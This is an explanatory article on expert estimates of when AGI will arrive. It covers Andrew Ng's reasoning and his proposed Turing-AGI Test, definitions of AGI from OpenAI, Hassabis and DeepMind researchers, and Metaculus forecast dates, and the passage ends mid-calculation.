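# How far away is AGI? Expert estimates, and why yearly progress toward it is hard to measure

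## What an estimate of the time to AGI consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of intellectual tasks, so that one system could keep a company's accounts, write a history thesis and learn an unfamiliar trade. Experts disagree by decades about when such a system will exist. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, considers it "many decades away" (PYMNTS, *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks it is two to three years away (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks it is already here by the test his interviewer set, which was whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*).

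Ng and Huang spoke within a month of each other in early 2026, so newer AI systems can't explain the gap between their estimates. Different definitions of AGI explain some of it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* that no definition is universally accepted. But Ng and Hassabis define AGI in nearly the same way. Ng means AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and Hassabis, in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Their estimates are still decades apart, so the definition can only be one of several things that go into an estimate.

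### Language models and benchmarks

Most of the recent progress that these people are judging is in large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the network is given passages of text, mostly from the internet, and predicts a missing part of each one. The training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly in a way that should improve the next prediction. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, describes this loop running over trillions of pieces of data. Developers call this stage pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained contains a great deal of knowledge but regularly produces crazy output, as might be expected when it has learned to imitate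 the internet.

Reinforcement learning comes next. In one form, human raters pick the more useful of the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those. In another, which became popular in 2024, the model writes out a chain of reasoning to solve problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical puzzles. When the final answer is right, the training program strengthens the tendencies that led to it. Developers then connect the model to a memory and to tools such as a web browser, so that it can make a plan, carry out a step, look at the result and revise the plan. A model equipped this way is called an agent. Agents matter to the dispute about dates because most people's idea of AGI involves doing work, and much of it can't be done by answering one question at a time.

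Researchers can't measure the distance to AGI directly, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of science questions that people with a PhD in the subject can mostly answer but other people mostly can't, even after searching Google for half an hour. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than random guessing. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 70%, which 80,000 Hours says is about the same as the PhDs' score.

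That is fast progress, but it is much harder to say how much of the way to AGI it covers. A system could answer every GPQA Diamond question correctly and still be unable to do an ordinary office job. 80,000 Hours, which takes the possibility of AGI by 2030 very seriously, says that AI still can't do most jobs because jobs involve projects lasting weeks or years, coordination with colleagues, and tasks that nobody has clearly defined.

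### The five parts

Anyone who puts a date on AGI relies on five things, whether or not they have thought about them separately:

1. a finish line, meaning what a system must be able to do before it counts as AGI;
2. a scale on which to measure progress towards that line;
3. a present position on the scale;
4. a rate, meaning how far AI moves along the scale in a year;
5. an assumption about whether that rate will hold.

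In the simplest case the rate never changes, and the estimate is a division:

years left = (distance remaining) / (distance covered per year)

The distance remaining is the difference between the level that counts as AGI and the current level, so both need to be measured on the same scale. The fifth part is the assumption that progress in every future year will equal last year's, which is easy to miss because it has no symbol of its own.

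An estimate of the time to AGI depends on how much progress remains as well as how fast it is being made, so people who agree about the past year's progress can still expect very different dates. Suppose Anna and Ben are walking to a town neither has visited, and they agree that they cover 20 kilometres a day. Anna's map shows the town 60 kilometres ahead, so she expects to arrive in three days. Ben's map shows it 600 kilometres ahead, so he expects to need thirty. Another day at the same pace wouldn't change either expected arrival date. If they doubled their pace, both would expect to arrive sooner, but Ben would still expect to walk ten times as long as Anna. Similarly, a year of fast progress in AI can make everyone expect AGI sooner without bringing them into agreement. Passing the 60-kilometre mark without finding a town would be evidence against Anna's map, but she might say that a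 hamlet by the road was the town, just as people can disagree about what counts as AGI.

The walkers can also be wrong about the other parts of the estimate. If they joined the road in fog, they may be wrong about where they started and so about where they are now. Their scale may also be misleading. A pedometer measures how far they walk, and on a winding road 20 kilometres of walking might bring them only 8 kilometres nearer to the town. If Ben's 600 kilometres is a straight line on the map, he then needs 75 days instead of 30. A benchmark can have the same fault when its scores rise quickly on skills that contribute little to the whole range of human work.

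The time also depends on the pace. Suppose that Ben's map is right, 600 kilometres of road remain, and they walk 20 kilometres a day for the first ten days. If they keep that pace, the whole journey takes thirty days. If the road then turns uphill and their pace halves, it takes fifty. If they find bicycles instead and cover 80 kilometres a day, it takes fifteen. Their progress over the first ten days is the same in all three cases.

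80,000 Hours expects computing power and research effort to keep growing until at least 2028, and then probably to run into limits on chips, electricity and the supply of researchers. Progress that used to take two years might then take five to seven. But it also thinks AI systems might take over enough of AI research to fit three to five years of progress into less than one. A forecaster's estimated date for AGI can depend more on how likely they consider each of these possibilities than on anything that happened last year.

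A hunch about when AGI will arrive also combines a remaining distance with a rate of progress, though the person may never have considered either. Someone who expects to live another forty years and says AGI won't come in their lifetime has probably done no arithmetic. But their view implies either that last year's progress covered less than a fortieth of the remaining distance or that progress will slow down. Asking which of the two they believe is usually more useful than arguing about the date.

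### One estimate taken apart

80,000 Hours gives a calculation in which all five parts are explicit. The companies with the most advanced AI models together earn around $100 billion a year at the current pace, and their revenue has grown more than threefold a year for over four years. If this growth continues, revenue will reach $10 trillion in about four years, or around 2030. 80,000 Hours argues that an AI industry of that size would probably be selling something close to AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do remotely.

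In this estimate, the endpoint is AI that can do most remote work, and $10 trillion of revenue is the proxy for reaching it. The scale is revenue, the present position is $100 billion, and the rate is a tripling every year. Because revenue multiplies each year, the remaining distance is expressed as a factor, in this case 100. Four years of tripling would multiply revenue by 81, which is close enough.

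The present position is the most certain of these, since companies know roughly what they earn. The finish line is much less certain. The same article calls $10 trillion an order-of-magnitude guess, because $1 trillion seems too low and $100 trillion would come close to the output of the whole world economy. If revenue triples each year, it would reach $1 trillion in about two years and $100 trillion in a little over six. The growth rate is also uncertain. Revenue has grown faster in 2026, at 5.5 times a year, and at that rate it would reach $10 trillion in less than three years.

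The scale is the weakest part of the calculation. Revenue measures what customers will pay for, and they might pay enormous sums for AI that is excellent at programming and a few other tasks but poor at the rest. Revenue could therefore reach the expected level before AGI exists. It could also get there well after, because businesses take time to adopt new tools. The calculation is still useful because a reader who doubts the answer can say which number they would change.

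Some people would reject the picture of a road because they think AI still lacks some basic idea, and nobody can be partway to having an idea. Their estimate has the same parts in a cruder form. The finish line is the discovery, the scale has only two readings (found and not found), and the rate is the chance of finding it in any one year. If that chance is 3% every year, the average wait is 1/0.03, or about 33 years, but the discovery is more likely than not to have happened after about 23 years. This estimate also makes an assumption about the future, that the yearly chance stays constant, which 80,000 Hours doubts. It argues that powerful AI is most likely to arrive while computing power and the number of researchers are growing fastest, which is now, and that the yearly chance will fall substantially if those years pass without it.

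### Timelines and median dates

Nobody knows the five parts exactly, and uncertainty in one multiplies uncertainty in another. Suppose a forecaster thinks the remaining distance is between 20 and 100 units on some scale, and that AI covers between 2 and 4 units a year. The shortest wait is then 20/4, or 5 years, and the longest is 100/2, or 50 years. The distance is uncertain by a factor of five and the rate by a factor of two, so the wait is uncertain by a factor of ten, even if the rate stays constant.

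Careful forecasters spread their belief about when AGI will arrive over many years. In the field, a person's "timeline" is their estimate of the arrival date, usually a probability distribution over possible dates. People most often summarize this distribution by its median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived.

A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and an 80% chance by 2100. Her median date is 2045, but she thinks AGI is very unlikely to arrive in that particular year. She puts 40% on the fifteen years between 2030 and 2045, which averages a little under 3% a year. A newspaper might still report that she predicts AGI in 2045, which would misrepresent her view. She could also describe her view accurately to two audiences and leave them with opposite impressions, by telling one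 that there is a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2030 and the other that there is a one-in-five chance of not seeing it this century.

The last fifth of her probability covers every date after 2100 and the possibility that AGI never arrives. That possibility is one reason forecasters prefer the median to the average. An average can't be calculated when one of the outcomes is "never", but a median can, as long as "never" gets less than half of the probability.

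A median also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A second forecaster might give 10% by 2043, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2047. His median date is the same as the first forecaster's. But a government could put off most of its preparations for ten years if it believed him, and not if it believed the first forecaster, who thinks there is a real chance that AGI will arrive within about four years.

Distributions like hers are common among people who write about the subject. The writer at 80,000 Hours very roughly puts 40% on transformative AI within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else. The writer adds that these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

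Such distributions often peak in the early years and have a long tail stretching into later ones, so the most likely single year, or mode, comes before the median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Several newspapers later wrote as if the group had been confident that AGI, or a similar milestone, would arrive in 2027. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that it had never been confident of any particular year, and that some reports had compared its old mode with a newer median. Its estimates had moved later in the meantime, but part of the delay those reports described came from comparing a mode with a median.

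## Andrew Ng's estimate and his reasons

Andrew Ng's doubts about AGI are those of an insider who has spent most of his career trying to make AI more powerful. In 2010, as a professor at Stanford, he proposed that Google train neural networks, the family of systems that LLMs belong to, on vast amounts of data with a lot of computing power, and suggested that this could lead to AGI. At the time, an interest in AGI could get someone labelled a kook, according to a 2023 TIME profile of him. Google accepted the proposal, and Ng founded Google Brain. People told him it was a bad career move, according to Stellar Moments' *Andrew Ng* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave at Davos that January. They were wrong, because today's LLMs are built in much the same way, with bigger networks and more data.

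He later led a 1,300-person AI group at the Chinese company Baidu. He is also one of the field's best-known teachers. More than 100,000 people signed up when he put his Stanford machine-learning course online in 2011, according to NDTV's *The Boy Who Copied Code From A Book* (2026). He co-founded Coursera a year later.

### What he has said since 2010

Ng told TIME that he had been "quite bullish about AGI" in 2010. By 2023 he still saw no reason why AI wouldn't get there someday, but he said that "someday feels quite far". In 2024 he told Techsauce that AGI was decades away, and Business Insider quoted him as adding, "I hope we get there in our lifetime, but I'm not sure." In a February 2026 interview with Fast Company, he said AGI was "many decades away" and also called AI "closer than before", as PYMNTS reported. He again said decades on the podcast *Silicon Valley Girl* in late August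 2026, according to The AI Corner (2026), a newsletter, and *吴恩达最新播客:AI 恐慌是被制造出来的* (2026), a user's notes in Chinese on NetEase.

Ng's answer stayed at "decades" from 2024 to 2026, while AI improved a great deal. The word is too vague to show whether he changed his mind. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could truthfully have said "decades" in both years, and so could someone whose expected date had moved from 2070 to 2050. The 2024 estimate would be clearly wrong only if AGI arrived before about 2044.

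His remark about "our lifetime" makes his estimate slightly more specific. Ng turned 48 in 2024, so he can reasonably hope to live into the 2060s. If he isn't sure whether AGI will come by then, he must think there is a real chance of either outcome. That is less pessimistic than "many decades away" sounds, and it roughly fits his description of a year's progress as one year of a journey of perhaps 50 years.

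### From the definition to the date

Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. His usual examples are writing a PhD thesis and learning to drive a truck. In the Davos interview, he was more specific, describing a thesis that takes five years and a driver who learns to get a truck through a jungle in minutes.

To write the thesis, an AI would have to keep working on one original project for years, and to learn to drive the truck, it would have to pick up a skill from very little experience. People can learn to drive that quickly partly because they already have years of practice at seeing, moving and judging distances. AI models learn very differently. Ng pointed out at Davos that they absorb far more text and images than any person could in a lifetime, yet remain dumber than people in important ways.

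It isn't clear which humans the definition refers to. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an older letter to readers of his newsletter, Ng described AGI as a system that can learn any mental task "that a typical human can". Typical humans don't write PhD theses, so the thesis example implies a higher standard. If AI has to do everything that at least one person can do, it must match the best physicist, the best translator and the best truck driver, which no single human could do.

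The word "any" also makes the date later, because AGI arrives only when AI can do the hardest task. Suppose AI masters 95 of 100 kinds of intellectual task by 2030 and the last five by 2060. By Ng's definition, AGI would arrive in 2060. So Ng can be enthusiastic about present AI and still expect a long wait for AGI. The AI Corner reports that on the August podcast he cited research by economists who break jobs into tasks, and concluded from it that AI could do 30% to 40% of many jobs.

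The word "any" pushes the date back further if the missing abilities are separate problems. Suppose AI lacks ten abilities and each has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten by then is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they all depend on the same discovery, the chance is still 90%.

According to The AI Corner, Ng expects the list of tasks that AI can't do to take decades to work through, which suggests that he sees them as many separate problems. But several of his examples seem to share one problem. In *Don't Believe The Hype!*, another of his letters, he wrote that he wouldn't trust a leading LLM by itself to prioritise his calendar, screen job applications or choose his lunch. One of his teams built a decent application screener, but only after a lot of customisation. He attributed the need for customisation partly to AI's lack of efficient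 ways to learn from feedback and repeated exposure to a task, which is how a new employee learns the boss's priorities and the truck driver learns to drive through the jungle. A single advance in learning from experience could therefore remove a large part of his list at once.

Ng told TIME he was very confident that scaling up transformers, the network design behind LLMs, wouldn't be enough by itself to reach AGI. In late 2025 he gave NBC News a more practical reason, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’*. People still train AI with complicated recipes and a lot of manual work, and he saw "no way" that this would lead all the way to AGI by itself. He expects scaling to bring further gains, but he thinks AGI also needs breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. He once read many neuroscience papers looking for ideas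 and found them mostly useless, because neuroscientists barely understand how the brain works.

This is the weakest step in his case. At Davos he agreed with Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, that LLMs alone aren't a path to AGI, and added that the same is true of any technology that exists today. If he's right, AGI needs something new, but that doesn't tell us how long it will take to find. Within a year or so of his TIME interview, developers had already added something new by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, though Ng may not count that as the kind of breakthrough he meant. To get from "we need breakthroughs" to "many decades", he needs some view of how many are missing and how often they come, and he doesn't give one.

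In his older letter, Ng drew a more cautious conclusion from nearly the same premise. He wrote that learning algorithms "likely yet to be invented" would get us to AGI someday, and that there was "no telling if or when". That conclusion seems more natural if nobody knows what is missing, and it allows for either a very long wait or a short one.

Ng's argument doesn't rely on slow progress either. On a 2024 podcast, *The Next Big Questions in AI Research with Andrew Ng*, he said that to the people building a technology, it looks perhaps 50% better every year. He said he was making the number up, but at that rate AI would be about 190,000 times better after thirty years. Either AGI is an enormous distance away on that scale, or the yearly improvement is mostly in things that don't bring AGI closer. The second fits better with his view that the current path won't lead to AGI without further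 breakthroughs.

Ng recently underestimated how fast AI would progress, which gives some reason to expect more surprises. When asked at a conference for developers of AI agents what had moved faster than he expected over the past year, he said coding agents "probably took off faster than I would have guessed" (*The Future of AI Agents with Andrew Ng*, 2026). He also hadn't expected to be writing so much software on his phone. He knows this field very well, since he builds software himself and runs teams that do.

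However, coding is unusually well suited to current training methods, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. Nobody can check a career decision or a new research direction that way. In the same conversation, Ng said that AI's transformation of education, a field he also works in, had been overhyped and wasn't quite here yet. One underestimate about coding is a reason to extend his range to earlier dates, but it isn't enough to replace decades with years.

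### The Turing-AGI Test

Ng has also proposed the Turing-AGI Test, a way to check claims that AGI has arrived. He described it in a New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The test is named after the Turing Test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a computer or a person.

In Ng's version, the subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that the subject can do on the computer, much as a remote employee without a webcam would. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The subject doesn't know beforehand what the job will be. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

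Ng thinks the original Turing Test measures the wrong thing. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the test, imitating human typing errors helped to fool the judges, perhaps more than intelligence did. Developers now mostly want AI to do useful work, so he wants a test of whether it can.

He prefers a live judge to a benchmark for two reasons. When a benchmark's questions are public, developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly, so scores can rise faster than general ability. And any fixed set of questions covers only a small part of what intelligence includes. A judge who can invent any job is much harder to prepare for. The feedback also makes the test partly one of learning on the job, which is where Ng thinks AI is weakest.

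The letter leaves out most of the rules that would decide whether an AI passes the test for AGI, including how many jobs it must do, how many judges there should be and what share of the jobs it must pass. Suppose an AI can match a skilled human in 90% of all remote jobs. If the test consists of one randomly chosen job, the AI has a 90% chance of passing. If the test consists of twenty jobs and the AI must pass every one, its chance is about 12%. If it only has to pass fifteen of the twenty, its chance is about 99%.

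The choice of jobs matters just as much. A judge could favor the AI by picking jobs that are mostly writing and programming, or hurt its chances by picking jobs that depend on office gossip. Drawing the jobs at random from a list of remote occupations would prevent this, but someone would still have to write the list and decide whether an occupation with a million workers should count more than one with a thousand.

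The standard "as well as a skilled human" also needs a numerical threshold. Skilled people differ, so a rule that the AI must match the typical call-centre operator would fail about half of the human operators too. The organisers would need several professionals for each job, and would have to decide whether the AI must beat the weakest of them or the average. They should also keep the judges from knowing which subjects are human, which the letter doesn't mention, because a judge who knows may grade the AI more harshly or more generously.

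All of this would be expensive. If each job takes three days and there are fifty jobs with four professionals on each, the professionals' time alone comes to 600 working days. An AI company can run a fixed benchmark far more cheaply and as often as it likes.

Even if it were run well, Ng's test would be a poor measure of yearly progress. Because the judges invent new jobs each time, a higher pass rate in 2028 than in 2027 could mean that AI had improved or that the jobs were easier. Differences in difficulty would average out over enough randomly chosen jobs, but not over a handful. Fixed benchmarks have the opposite problem, since the tasks stay the same but developers can tune their models to them. Ng's test sets a criterion for reaching AGI, but as he describes it, it has no scale for measuring how far AI is from meeting that criterion.

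An AI could also pass the test without being AGI by Ng's own definition. The test lasts days, while the thesis takes five years, and it happens on a computer without a webcam, so it leaves out the truck. Ng argues that most people would expect a real AGI to pass. That is plausible, but it only makes passing a requirement for AGI, not proof of it. Yet he writes that it would be wonderful if companies aimed at the test to "claim the mantle of achieving AGI". That would be a lower standard than his definition, though still a much higher one than many companies use.

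The test could therefore be passed long before AGI arrives in his sense, and the letter gives no date for passing it. A date would show how much Ng disagrees with people who expect "AGI in five years." If he expects AI to pass the test in five years and meet his full definition in forty, they may disagree about very little that would matter to an employer. They disagree about nearly everything if he thinks passing will take decades too.

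### The charge that companies lower the bar

Ng attributes other people's predictions that AGI is near partly to how they define it. In the letter about his test, he wrote that businesses that say AGI is a few quarters away usually do so by setting a much lower bar. He says he has seen high-school students avoid certain fields because they think AGI will make those fields pointless, and chief executives plan investments around abilities that AI is unlikely to have in a year or two.

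Ng also thinks money influences definitions of AGI. His example on the August podcast was OpenAI, whose agreement with Microsoft gave it a financial reason to declare AGI early. The companies have since renegotiated the agreement, and Ng accepts that the incentive is gone, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). He argued that if we set the bar low enough, we could say AGI arrived thirty years ago.

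The charge applies fairly well to Jensen Huang and his billion-dollar-company test, but not to Demis Hassabis. Although Hassabis also has a company to promote, his standard for AGI is about as high as Ng's, so Ng needs a different argument against him.

Ng makes a related charge about warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Speaking in New Delhi in October 2026, he said that such claims bring publicity, help persuade investors that a company's technology is powerful, and help large companies get rules passed against cheaper rivals, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). If he is right, the same companies' forecasts of very powerful AI are also somewhat less credible.

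But people with no obvious commercial motive also give such warnings. The latest wave began when a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, resigned and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Constantin (2026) writes in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that her outlet's reporting found people were imitating each other rather than coordinating. Ng had already made his accusation to a US Senate forum in December 2023, so he didn't base it on this year's events.

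Ng has commercial interests of his own. The AI Wire notes that he runs several AI ventures, and it calls his claims about other companies' motives assertions rather than demonstrated facts. His AI Fund builds and finances companies that make AI applications, and he has invested in Crew AI, as boldstart's *Andrew Ng warns AI hype is distorting its true value* discloses. Such companies are worth more if the big developers won't soon have a general AI that does everything their products do. Ng wrote in *Don't Believe The Hype!* that some investors fear this will happen, and he told them that a huge set of applications is safe for a long time. He also chairs Coursera and leads LearnVector, a new tutoring company with $100 million in funding. Both depend on people believing that new skills will still be worth having.

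Not all of his interests would favor a late estimate. He sits on the board of Amazon, which sells computing power to AI developers and would presumably do well if AI advanced quickly. He is open about wanting lower expectations, partly because he fears that talk of imminent AGI will create another bubble and another collapse. Disappointment with AI has led to funding cuts before, in periods known as AI winters. He also said in New Delhi, "Frankly, I wish AI worked better," according to NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There*.

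Ng and OpenAI both have motives for their claims about AGI, which is a good reason to check those claims more carefully. But Ng's reasons for expecting a long wait are no better or worse because he owns companies.

### What would shorten his estimate

Ng hasn't said what would make him expect AGI sooner. Higher scores on fixed benchmarks probably wouldn't, given what he thinks of them, and neither would superhuman results in one field. In *AGI Progress Report*, an earlier letter, he compared LLMs' superhuman abilities to those of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but not close to AGI.

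An AI that learned on the job should matter more to Ng. Suppose a company had an off-the-shelf AI screen job applications, and over a few weeks it learned from its manager's comments until it was as good as an experienced recruiter, with no engineers adapting it. That would remove the limitation he complains about most. If the same AI then learned bookkeeping and customer support just as quickly, it would be hard to dismiss its success at screening as specific to one task.

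If AI systems could design and run most of their own training, Ng could no longer cite manual training as a reason for his estimate. The breakthroughs he is waiting for might also come sooner, because AI would be helping to look for them.

On the podcast he made a claim that people can check much earlier than his date for AGI. He said humans have a "context advantage" over AI. An experienced employee remembers the customer's expression when she heard the price, or knows what the boss is really worried about, and nobody has built a way to get such knowledge to an AI. According to the NetEase notes, he doesn't expect anyone to solve this within a few years. If AI systems in ordinary offices have that kind of knowledge by 2030, he will have overestimated how long one of the main things he thinks protects human jobs would last.

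Other sceptics are more specific about what is missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims that LLMs have made no progress on any of them, which seems too strong now that agents can plan and revise long pieces of programming work. But because the problems are named, readers can track which ones researchers solve and see whether the author's estimate changes. Ng doesn't name the breakthroughs he has in mind, so he could accept every new advance as real and still say that the important ones are missing.

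## Competing definitions of AGI and the dates they lead to

### What each definition requires

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Kahn reports. "Most" makes this an easier standard than Ng's "any", but how much easier depends on how much valuable work is physical. If 20% of the work, by value, needs a body, an AI without one would have to outperform humans at about 63% of the rest to reach half the total. If 45% needs a body, it would have to outperform them at about 91% of the rest. Two people could therefore accept the charter's definition and agree about everything AI can do today, but still expect AGI years apart because they disagree about how much valuable work is physical.

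The charter's threshold also shifts as AI improves, because the charter doesn't specify which year's prices to use when valuing work. Once machines translate almost for free, translation is worth much less, and work that machines do badly makes up a larger share of what is still valuable. An AI could therefore take over one profession after another without ever reaching "most" economically valuable work.

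Hassabis's standard is much higher. At Davos in January 2026 he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", according to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the answer at length. For Hassabis, the AI must be able to come up with a breakthrough mathematical conjecture as well as prove one. It must also be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and a new genre of art, as Picasso did. He then added physical intelligence, with elite athletes as his example.

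Like the strictest reading of Ng's definition, this standard is beyond any single human. In March 2026, a team at Hassabis's own company, Google DeepMind, proposed a far lower one. The team, which included co-founder Shane Legg, listed ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and suggested that AGI should at least match the median adult on all ten. The median would be based on a sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

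In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing a single threshold for AGI with levels. They rate a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it can do. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one beats everybody. They classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", the level below competent and roughly that of an unskilled person.

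Under this scheme, people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may simply have different levels in mind. Morris and colleagues thought "competent AGI" was closest to what most people mean by AGI. Their definition leaves out physical tasks but includes the ability to learn new skills. A competent system has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks, so it could still be very bad at some.

Huang's interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and suggested this might be five to 20 years away. Huang said it was possible now. He added that Fridman "didn't say forever", so a company that reached that value and soon collapsed would count. Later in the interview, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

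A test like this partly measures luck. If each of those 100,000 agents had a 1 in 100,000 chance of building a billion-dollar company, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%, and that success would tell us very little about how capable a typical agent is. The result also depends on investors' moods, because a company run entirely by AI might reach a billion-dollar valuation on novelty alone.

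| Definition | Physical skill | Learning on the job | Top-expert level | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on how much valuable work is physical | Not stated, though many jobs involve it | No | No |
| Hassabis | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the greatest scientists and artists | No |
| Morris and colleagues, "competent" level | No | Yes | No, the median skilled adult | No |
| The test Huang accepted | No | Not stated | No | Only low enough for the company to be worth $1 billion |

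Almost none of the definitions in the table include cost, which makes them less useful for predicting what AGI would change. An AI that outperformed every accountant but cost $1,000 an hour to run would count towards the "most" in the charter's definition, yet it would leave accounting much as it is.

For any one forecaster, a stricter definition of AGI generally means a later date. Someone who thinks AI will meet Hassabis's standard by 2031 must also expect it to be capable of most valuable work by then, because a machine with every human ability could do that work. But AI could become capable of that work without meeting his standard. Across forecasters, a stricter definition doesn't always come with a later date. Hassabis has the highest standard of the four and still expects AGI within a few years, while Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, says he shares Hassabis's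 definition and doesn't expect AGI this decade.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who wants to submit one. Two of its questions try to avoid the argument about definitions by naming tests. The easier one opened in January 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Its current title is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and its author is a user called Anthony. It requires a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

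- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that only common sense can settle;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the maths section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

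The system must also be unified, able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This rules out four separate programs behind one chat window. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria. If people dispute the result, Anthony and two AI experts of his choosing vote.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. It also requires a single system, but the tasks only have to be possible for at least some humans, according to a betting market of the same name that copies its criteria. Longterm Wiki lists four areas, which are a Turing test, robotics, and the MMLU and APPS benchmarks. The Turing test lasts two hours, participants can send images and audio, and the judges try to identify the machine. The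 robotics task is to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the AI must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. On APPS, it must solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

Neither list covers everything that people mean by AGI. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them* describes how a developer could train an existing LLM further on SAT maths, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. That one network would then handle all of these tasks, as the weak question requires, but it might be worse than before at everything else.

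The table shows how the median dates have moved. The latest are from Metaculus's list of questions in late October 2026.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

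The forecasters are much less certain than these dates make them look. In October 2026, their forecast for the general question gave a 25% chance of a date before March 2028 and a 25% chance of one after October 2036.

### Why the weaker question's date moved later

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, even though AI models improved a lot during that time. The question's unusual criteria may explain this. They include playing a 1980s video game, and AI can improve a lot without anyone testing it on that game.

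All four criteria have problems of this kind. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this test would be the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail. A judge could unmask most commercial chatbots by asking for something their developers trained them to refuse, which has little to do with intelligence. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on one large set of Winograd schemas, but developers now rarely publish a score. Today's leading models can do the maths, but they may be unable to meet the SAT condition because they learned from so much of the internet that they have probably seen more than ten SAT exams.

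The remaining requirement is *Montezuma's Revenge*. A specialised OpenAI system usually found 22 of the game's 24 rooms, and occasionally all of them, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans*, but it couldn't also take an exam. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that AI has already met the weak question's criteria in spirit and that the game keeps the question open. A trader on the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against weak AGI arriving by then because of the game and the rule about a unified system.

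General-purpose models have become much better at games since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played through the 3D puzzle game *Portal* by itself in about 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. That run wouldn't satisfy a *Montezuma*-style rule, because the game paused while the model was thinking and the model received the player's position as well as the screen image. CozyBlaze, the enthusiast who set it up, warned against treating it as a benchmark. But the run suggests that the Atari game may still be unbeaten mainly because nobody has made a serious attempt with a recent model.

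These criteria explain why the question is still open, but they explain the drift less well, because they were just as odd in August 2025 as in July 2026. Forecasters may have slowly realised that nobody was going to run the tests, which probably accounts for some of the drift. A simpler explanation is that a year passed without the question resolving.

A forecast for an event that could come soon has to move later if the event doesn't come. In August 2025, Metaculus's forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Suppose they spread their probability evenly between those dates. By late July 2026, dates holding about 36% of the probability had gone by. That leaves 64%, and the new median is the date that splits the 64% in half:

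36% + 64%/2 = 68%

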